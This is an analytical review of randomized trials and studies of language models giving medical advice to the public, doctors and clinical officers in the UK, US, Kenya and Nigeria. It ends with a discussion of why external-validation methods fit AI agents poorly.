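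Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which they describe as the largest user study of large language models (LLMs) for medical self-diagnosis. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

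Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which could search the internet) or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list.

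The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Model names a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
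| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. Participants using any one of the three models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's, but the control group did significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. If model users named one in about 33% of cases, the control group did so in about 46%. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

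Bean and colleagues write in their summary of the trial that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions, but the trial found no clear difference for deciding where to get care, which probably matters more to a patient's safety. Participants' opinions did not match the results, since the GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

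### Where the information was lost

When people described the scenarios in their own words, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the possible answers. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details.

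Participants who described their symptoms slightly differently sometimes received opposite advice. Two of them told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second to seek emergency care. Emergency care was correct, because the scenario described bleeding on the brain. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of such bleeding. That omission may explain the different answers, but the advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms the first participant did report can also indicate meningitis.

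Some errors had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it gave both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

Even more was lost between the model's answer and the participant's. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Two seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". However, people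 could sometimes correct a model. In a conversation about kidney stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it to the right conclusion.

A simple formula separates the two losses:

p = m × k + (1 − m) × s

The model named a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, and 34.5% of participants named one in their answers. Therefore, at most half of the participants who saw a relevant condition in the conversation included one in their answer. If 10% of the other participants named one anyway, that share was about 45%.

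The model's score on complete scenarios affects only m. With k at 0.50 and s at zero, if that score had been 100% instead of 95% and m had risen in proportion, to about 0.73, p would have risen only from 34.5% to about 36%. If participants had instead kept every relevant condition the model named, p would have doubled to 69%. A model's score alone therefore does not determine how well a person does with it. The ranking of the three models also changed. Command R+ had the lowest score on conditions when tested alone and the highest in conversation, though the margins of error in conversation overlap. Its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

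### Why cheaper tests did not predict the result

Developers commonly test models' medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a collection from medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions on the doctors' lists. The models usually passed the 60% mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a scenario's questions while participants' success rate on that scenario was below 20%. Across scenarios, question scores and participants' success rates were largely uncorrelated.

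An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a set of possible answers. The model doesn't have to draw out a missing symptom or persuade anyone to accept its conclusion, so neither of the losses in the trial can occur. The large gap in scores is stronger evidence than the lack of correlation, because some scenarios had too few matching questions for a precise score. There were six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding on the brain.

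The researchers also tried simulated patients as a cheaper substitute for human testers. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use simple language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best action in 57.3%, so they also lost some information, but much less than people did.

The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to human participants' success, and their success at choosing an action was only weakly related. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best action either every time or never, whereas people's answers varied. One likely reason is that a language model reports a written scenario more completely than a person does. It may also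 use medical knowledge when it chooses among suggestions, despite its instructions.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors also did worse with a model than the model did alone, so participants' lack of medical knowledge cannot fully explain the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 US doctors access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. All 50 could use their normal reference sources, and they had an hour for up to six written cases about real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

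For each case, doctors proposed three diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from. Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it (2 to 30). The intervals are wide because the trial was small, and GPT-4's result comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases.

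All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so the gap did not arise simply because doctors ignored it. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had no training and could use GPT-4 however they liked. Doctors who used language models more than once a month had an estimated gain of 5 points, but the interval (−7 to 16) is too wide to confirm that experience helped.

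GPT-4's high score does not show that it could diagnose patients unaided. Clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients and summarised the findings, so GPT-4 started with information that members of the public in the UK trial often failed to provide.

### What the redesign changed

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close this gap by changing how doctors used GPT-4. They recruited 70 doctors in December 2024 and January 2025 and used the same six cases and scoring system. They did not train the model further. Instead, they wrote a long set of standing instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure:

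- The doctor copies the whole case into the system, after watching a live demonstration.
- GPT-4 gives five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the three of each that the doctor must submit, to broaden the doctor's thinking.
- The system combines the doctor's and GPT-4's analyses in a table that marks where they agree and disagree and briefly criticises each diagnosis.
- The doctor can question GPT-4 before submitting a final answer.

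Copying the case to the model prevents information from being lost. The table makes the model's suggestions harder to overlook and gives the doctor reasons to accept or reject them.

The trial compared two ways of using GPT-4. In one group, doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, and the table was optional. In the other, doctors answered first, then saw GPT-4's analysis and the table and decided whether to revise their answers. Average scores were 85% when GPT-4 went first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional sources. The 3-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was also not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores, though only 30 of its answers were scored.

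The 75% is the average score for the first answers of the doctors who later saw GPT-4's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. Their rise to 82% is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and a second look at the case might have raised their scores somewhat even without GPT-4. The 10-point lead of the group that saw GPT-4's analysis first is stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned doctors to the two groups. The 75% baseline is close to the 74% in the earlier trial, so it doesn't seem unusually low.

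Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new procedure, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is a good argument that a better model wasn't the cause, but about 39% of the doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. No group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results cannot separate the effect of the procedure from that of the doctors' greater experience. They also don't show which part of the procedure helped. The combined table may not have been essential, because the group for whom it was optional did at least as well.

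The redesign had its own problems. When GPT-4 was given the doctor's answers before it answered, it tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them, which makes a second opinion less useful. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in the group that answered first, compared with 3% in the other group. Among the doctors who answered first, consulting GPT-4 raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered it in 8%.

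Some users gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. The students had more to gain than experienced doctors, and they may have had fewer ideas of their own to prefer over the model's answer. The loss between model and user therefore varies, so developers can't account for it by subtracting a fixed percentage from a test score.

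### Newer models and real patients

The models in the UK trial date from 2024, and GPT-4 is older. A newer model could reduce the losses by asking about missing symptoms or giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether the people using them will benefit.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that part of the problem is how developers train language models. Training teaches a model to continue the text it is given, which does not teach it to notice what is missing. This plausibly explains why a model might answer before it has enough information, but the paper's main evidence about users is still the UK trial. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines newer models' advice on how urgently to seek care,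 but had no human participants.

It is also unclear how the UK results would change if the participants were ill. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to persist than someone earning £2.25 for a study. But a real patient may be frightened, and has no written description containing all the important facts. Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they note that results might differ for rarer conditions. A repeat of the trial would also need a different control group, because AI summaries in search results were still limited in 2024, and someone who searches the web today may well be reading a language model's answer.

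Other recent studies do not fill the gap. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared real users of two symptom-assessment tools from Infermedica, a company that employs some of the researchers. One tool was a fixed questionnaire, and the other was a conversation run by a language model. Both used the same separate system for medical reasoning, and the researchers did not assign users at random.

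*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, has finished. According to its registration, it enrolled 6,360 adults. Each read one of 48 written cases and answered once without help, then again after using either a search engine or a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1). This design can measure how much each tool changes people's answers. But the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with the language model or under three minutes with the search engine. If hasty participants give worse answers, the higher cut-off could favour the language model. The registration gives no results, and these participants were not ill either.

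No published trial has yet repeated the UK comparison using current models and people seeking help for their own symptoms, so nobody knows whether less performance is lost when people work with a model than in 2024.

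## Language-model advice in working clinics

The trials of doctors using GPT-4 relied on written cases, so the doctors did not examine patients. Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have since tested language models during real clinic visits. The most thoroughly studied tool is AI Consult, which the clinic chain Penda Health in Nairobi built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat most patients without a doctor.

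### The first version

Language models do well on written questions from similar settings. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports that the models' answers to community health workers' questions scored higher than clinicians' answers on every measure and cost less than one five-hundredth as much.

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice when an officer clicked a button. Eight months later officers were using it in 47% of visits. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, some officers skipped it because they felt confident without it.

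*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which officers had used this version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits but included something potentially harmful in 7.8%. Both figures can be true because several paragraphs of sound advice can include one unsuitable drug. Some errors occurred because the model was unfamiliar with the setting. For example, it read "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

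Officers adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of 115 cases, though follow-up found no harm to patients. In 118 visits, the model's advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes. The advice therefore made notes safer less than twice as often as it made them riskier. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites these results as evidence that high average performance can hide rare harms.

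### A redesign and fewer recorded errors

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the second version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. This version checks the record in the background whenever an officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. A red pop-up marks a serious concern that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

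Much of the work went into timing the advice. Penda considered running the check when an officer sent a patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable changing it. Staff who watched officers at work also found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, so Penda rewrote the software to return answers in under three seconds on average.

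From January to April 2025, the tool ran for all officers in 15 clinics, but only a randomly chosen half in each clinic could see its alerts. At first, seeing the alerts made little difference, and both groups left a serious concern unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then coached the officers, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved serious concern fell to 20% among officers who saw alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

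The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. After the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9, which implies the following error rates:

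Diagnosis: (1 / 18.1) / 0.160 ≈ 35% without the tool, 29% with it

Treatment: (1 / 13.9) / 0.127 ≈ 57% without the tool, 49% with it

Reviewers therefore still found a treatment error in about half the visits with the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The coaching probably helped, but Penda also sped up the software and adjusted its alerts that month, so the study cannot separate these effects.

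The reviewers saw only the written record. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (600 characters versus 490 by the end), and a fuller note can remove an apparent error without changing the patient's care. When GPT-4.1 rather than physicians rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the notes of officers with the tool as they wrote them.

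In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

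### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial of the second version began at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which events counted. Neither group knew which patients had seen an officer who used the tool.

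| Outcome | Without tool | With tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
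| Hospitalization or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an event with the tool by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The notes were clearly better with the tool, but the trial found no clear improvement in the prescribing and diagnostic decisions it measured. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

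### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. The same discrepancy appears in news coverage. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

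The raw counts were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 among 4,654 without it:

raw odds ratio = (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The adjusted figure of 0.77 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If the tool group had more patients from clinics where treatment fails more often, its raw total would look worse even if the tool helped everywhere. This hypothetical example has two clinics:

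| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tool | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |
| Without tool | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most of the patients seen with the tool attend clinic A, where failures are more common. A few busy officers with many failures could also have caused the reversal, because the raw total counts every patient equally, whereas the statistical model gives less weight to each additional patient of the same officer.

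The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, because randomly assigning 103 officers balances the clinics much less reliably than randomly assigning thousands of patients would. But a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they are not independent, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

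### What a rare outcome lets a trial detect

The confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 ranges from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A standard formula shows how quickly the required number of patients grows when the effect is smaller:

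patients per group ≈ 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance level, and the factor of 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for similarities among patients seen by the same officer. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 3,500 patients per group, or 7,000 in total. Detecting a 23% reduction, from 2% to 1.54%, takes about 19,000 per group, or 39,000 in total, four times as many as the trial enrolled.

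Hospitalization and death are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between outcomes that are easier to attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more clinically. Note quality is a proxy outcome that responds quickly to advice, while a patient's recovery also depends on the illness, the patient's circumstances and whether they take the medicine. In the sepsis and mammography trials, too, it was easier to show faster treatment or more cancers detected than fewer deaths.

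The two Penda studies also show that the proxy and the outcome are only loosely connected. Reviewers in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most of these errors therefore do not lead to a recorded failure within two weeks. One of the researchers told the University of Birmingham that many patients have illnesses that go away without treatment. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, can take years to cause harm. Better notes could still improve health, but the trial does not show that they did.

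The comparison may also understate what the tool can do elsewhere, because Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback. Some officers in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study and learned from it. In that study, among officers who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a serious concern fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had begun to avoid common mistakes.

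### Red alerts that officers did not follow

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officer's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases and unjustified in the other 716. Officers had followed the advice fully just 195 times, so in at least 521 of the unjustified cases they had followed it only partly or not at all. Much of the advice's potential benefit was probably lost this way. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the advice.

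However, the panel judged from records, and an officer may have had a good reason that the record did not contain. For example, a patient might have refused a test or already tried a drug.

### Doctors who saw the patient and doctors who read the notes

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared these two points of view directly in a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received a language model's feedback and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The ratings cover 450 patients because a software error had fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks.

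The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. It did reduce the share of plans with a missing medication from 38% to 36%.

Three academic doctors also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two reviewers rating each plan. The table compares their ratings with those of the doctors who had examined the same patients.

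| | Academic doctors | Doctors who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice (95% CI) | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to 6) |
| Original plan rated less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan rated less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic doctors clearly preferred the revised plans, but the examining doctors did not. The sample is small, and the two confidence intervals overlap. The patients were also atypical, because the researchers selected cases in which the examining doctor saw serious harm or a large difference between the plans.

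Abaluck and colleagues argue that reviews of notes favor plans that are consistent with the note. Suppose a woman has a fever and pain when urinating, but the health worker asks only about the fever. The model reads the note and recommends a malaria test, and the health worker adds one. A reviewer approves the plan because it fits the note and, like the model, cannot tell that a symptom is missing. A doctor who asks the woman about other symptoms would suspect a urinary infection and see that the plan misses it.

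This is a good reason for caution about the first Penda study, whose reviewers had only the officer's record. It explains less of the disagreement in Nigeria, where the academic doctors could also read the examining doctor's notes and the test results. The disagreement there seems to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors placed more value than the examining doctors did on the changes the model's advice made to these patients' care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the examining doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. In their instructions to the model, the clinics had called high blood pressure a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition.

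Laboratory tests provided a check independent of either group's opinion. The researchers offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, including tests nobody had ordered. The table counts patients with a known result, and patients without relevant symptoms count as negative.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who tested positive | 15 | 15 | 49 |
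| Positive patients for whom the original plan ordered the test | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Same, revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Same, examining doctor | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative patients for whom the original plan ordered the test | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Same, revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |

The advice removed 22 unnecessary malaria tests but added 36 unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and it raised detected cases only from 19 to 20. The examining doctors were not a perfect standard either, since they detected 16 of the 79 cases, but they ordered far fewer unnecessary tests.

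### Why health workers rarely filtered out bad advice

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the examining doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. The figures in Abaluck and colleagues' study imply that health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, which suggests that they had trouble telling good advice from bad.

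One likely reason is that recognising bad advice takes the same knowledge as writing a good plan. A health worker who does not know when to test for anaemia cannot easily tell whether a recommendation to test for it is sensible. The health workers did better with general care advice than with advice on laboratory tests, where their choices were little better than chance. Members of the public in the UK trial had similar difficulty choosing among a model's suggestions.

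Missing information explains some of the bad recommendations. When the researchers replaced the health worker's observations with the examining doctor's and ran the model again, its recommendations about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

These comparisons treat the doctor's plan as correct, though it sometimes was not, and GPT-5 sorted the recommendations. Some advice counted as bad may therefore have been good.

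### Older models and light integration

Supporters of such tools can reply that these results come from early systems. The Penda trial and the Nigerian study both ran in the first seven months of 2025. Penda used GPT-4o because it was fast, and more capable models such as o3 were not yet available when the first study took place. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better.

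The Nigerian tool was also a simple prototype that gave one round of written feedback. Each health worker used it for only about 25 to 40 patients and knew that a doctor would decide on the treatment. Weak integration into daily work is a less convincing explanation for the Penda result, because Penda spent months fitting its tool to the officers' work.

A better model would probably give less harmful advice and might detect when a note lacks an important symptom, but officers would not necessarily act on its advice. The panel already considered 92% of the red-alert advice safe and appropriate, yet officers followed it fully only about one time in five.

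A trial of a newer system would face the same shortage of treatment failures unless the system had a much larger effect. It could instead measure whether patients with laboratory-confirmed conditions get the right treatment. In Nigeria, the original plans had the wrong treatment in 7.4% of the cases checked and the revised plans in 7.0%, which was not a significant difference. Such errors are more common than treatment failures, and counting them does not depend on how well someone writes notes. But the measure covers only conditions with a reliable test, and it does not show whether patients recover.

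## Which assumptions of external validation hold for agents

The tools in Kenya and Nigeria gave advice on one patient at a time, and a health worker decided what to do with it. An agent acts and then has to work with the results of its own actions, so some of the assumptions behind external validation do not hold for it.

### What external validation estimates

A prediction model is a function f that turns a case x into an output f(x). A loss L measures how bad the output is when the correct answer is y. In the simplest version, L is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers collect n cases from a new place or period and calculate

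average loss = [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

This estimates the average loss over the whole population that the cases came from. If a model is wrong on 20 of 400 cases, its estimated loss is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. AUROC averages over pairs of cases instead of single cases, but it needs the same assumptions:

- Developers fix one task in advance.
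- The cases are a sample from a population that someone can describe.
- The function stays the same after the test.
- Someone can establish the correct answer for each case.
- The model's output does not determine its next input.

Even for prediction models, the result of external validation depends heavily on which population the researchers sampled. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients at academic centres and found that calibration got worse as the patients and their outcomes differed more from those in the development data. Good calibration at one new hospital may therefore mainly mean that the hospital resembles the original one. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scores each patient's similarity to the development data, which lets researchers separate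 errors on familiar kinds of patient from errors on unfamiliar ones. In its tests, errors rose as patients became less similar.

Comparing two populations requires a list of measurements that describes both, such as age and laboratory results. No such list exists for everything people might ask an agent to do.

### A sepsis model, a refund agent and an office agent

Two imaginary agents illustrate the differences. A refund agent for an online shop reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, checks the return policy and either pays a refund or refuses. A general office agent has access to an employee's email, calendar, files and web browser, and does whatever the employee asks.

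| Assumption | Sepsis model | Refund agent | General office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, fixed in advance | Holds | Mostly holds, though customers may ask for other things | Fails, because each user sets the task |
| A population that can be sampled | Holds for one hospital and period | Holds for past requests, but customers can adapt | Fails, because people keep finding new uses |
| An unchanging function | Holds until someone retunes the model | Holds only if the shop freezes the whole configuration | Rarely holds, because users add tools and files |
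| An answer that can be checked | Mostly holds, though definitions of sepsis differ | Mostly holds, because there is a written policy | Holds for some tasks only |
| Outputs do not determine the next input | Holds in a silent test, less so once staff respond | Fails within each conversation | Fails, and the effects can last into later tasks |

The sepsis model does not fully meet these assumptions, but researchers can state their definition of sepsis, freeze the model and run it silently. A shop learns much less from running its refund agent silently, because a customer who never sees the agent's first message cannot reply to it.

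The refund agent's customers may also adapt to it. If word spreads that the agent pays whenever someone mentions a damaged box, more people will mention one. A test that accurately represented the earlier customers will then no longer represent the current ones, even if nobody has changed the agent.

Nobody can draw a random sample of future requests to the office agent. Some of its work is easy to check, such as whether a meeting is in the calendar, but checking whether a summary of 40 emails left out the important one requires reading all 40.

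### Why an agent's loss depends on its own actions

An agent's loss applies to a whole trajectory. Call the task g, the agent's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the results of those actions r₁, r₂ and so on. A result may be a tool's output or a person's reply. With a vertical bar meaning "given", the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory) = P(g) × P(a₁ | g) × P(r₁ | g, a₁) × P(a₂ | g, a₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | g, a₁, r₁, a₂) × …

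and the agent's average loss is

average loss = sum over all trajectories of P(trajectory) × L(trajectory)

The model, with its prompt and settings, determines the probabilities of an agent's actions, and the tools and users determine the probabilities of the results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes this as a closed loop in which software interprets the model's text as an action, such as a database query, and feeds the result into the next prompt. In a silent test of a sepsis model, by contrast, the model's predictions don't affect the probability of any input.

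As a result, two agents given the same task can face different inputs as soon as their first actions differ. An agent's loss can also change when the shop replaces its order database or attracts less patient customers, even though the model stays the same.

Records of past work are also much less useful for testing agents. Researchers can run a sepsis model on another hospital's archive because it already contains the patients' blood pressure. Suppose a shop's archive contains a conversation in which a human clerk asked for a photograph and the customer sent one. If the agent asks for the order number instead, the archive doesn't contain the customer's answer. Researchers then have to test the agent on real customers or have a person or a program play the customer, and these stand-ins also make errors.

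### Errors over 20 steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the agent succeeds in

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of tasks. Raising the success rate per step to 99% would raise this to 82%, and completing 90% of tasks would take about 99.5% per step.

Real agents can notice some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step is

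0.95 + 0.05 × c

An agent that repairs four errors in five therefore does as well as one that gets 99% of steps right. But errors at some steps can't be repaired. If one of the 20 steps is an irreversible payment, the success rate is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.95, or about 78%.

Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right in four fifths of its tasks and 79% in the remaining fifth, where the instructions are confusing. It still gets 95% of steps right on average, but it now completes 82% of the easier tasks and about 1% of the confusing ones.

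| What happens to errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 36% |
| Independent, half repaired | 60% |
| Independent, four in five repaired | 82% |
| The same, but one step cannot be undone | 78% |
| Clustered in a fifth of tasks, never repaired | 66% |

In all five rows, the agent at first gets 95% of its steps right, so the score per step is a poor predictor of how many tasks it will finish. A developer who measures that score on steps from successful runs also doesn't learn what the agent does after a mistake puts it in a situation those runs never reached.

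An agent completes more tasks when its errors cluster than when they are independent, but it gains less from a second attempt. If someone could detect every failure and safely start again, a second attempt would raise completion from 36% to 59% with independent errors, but only from 66% to 78% with clustered ones, because the agent would fail most of the confusing tasks again.

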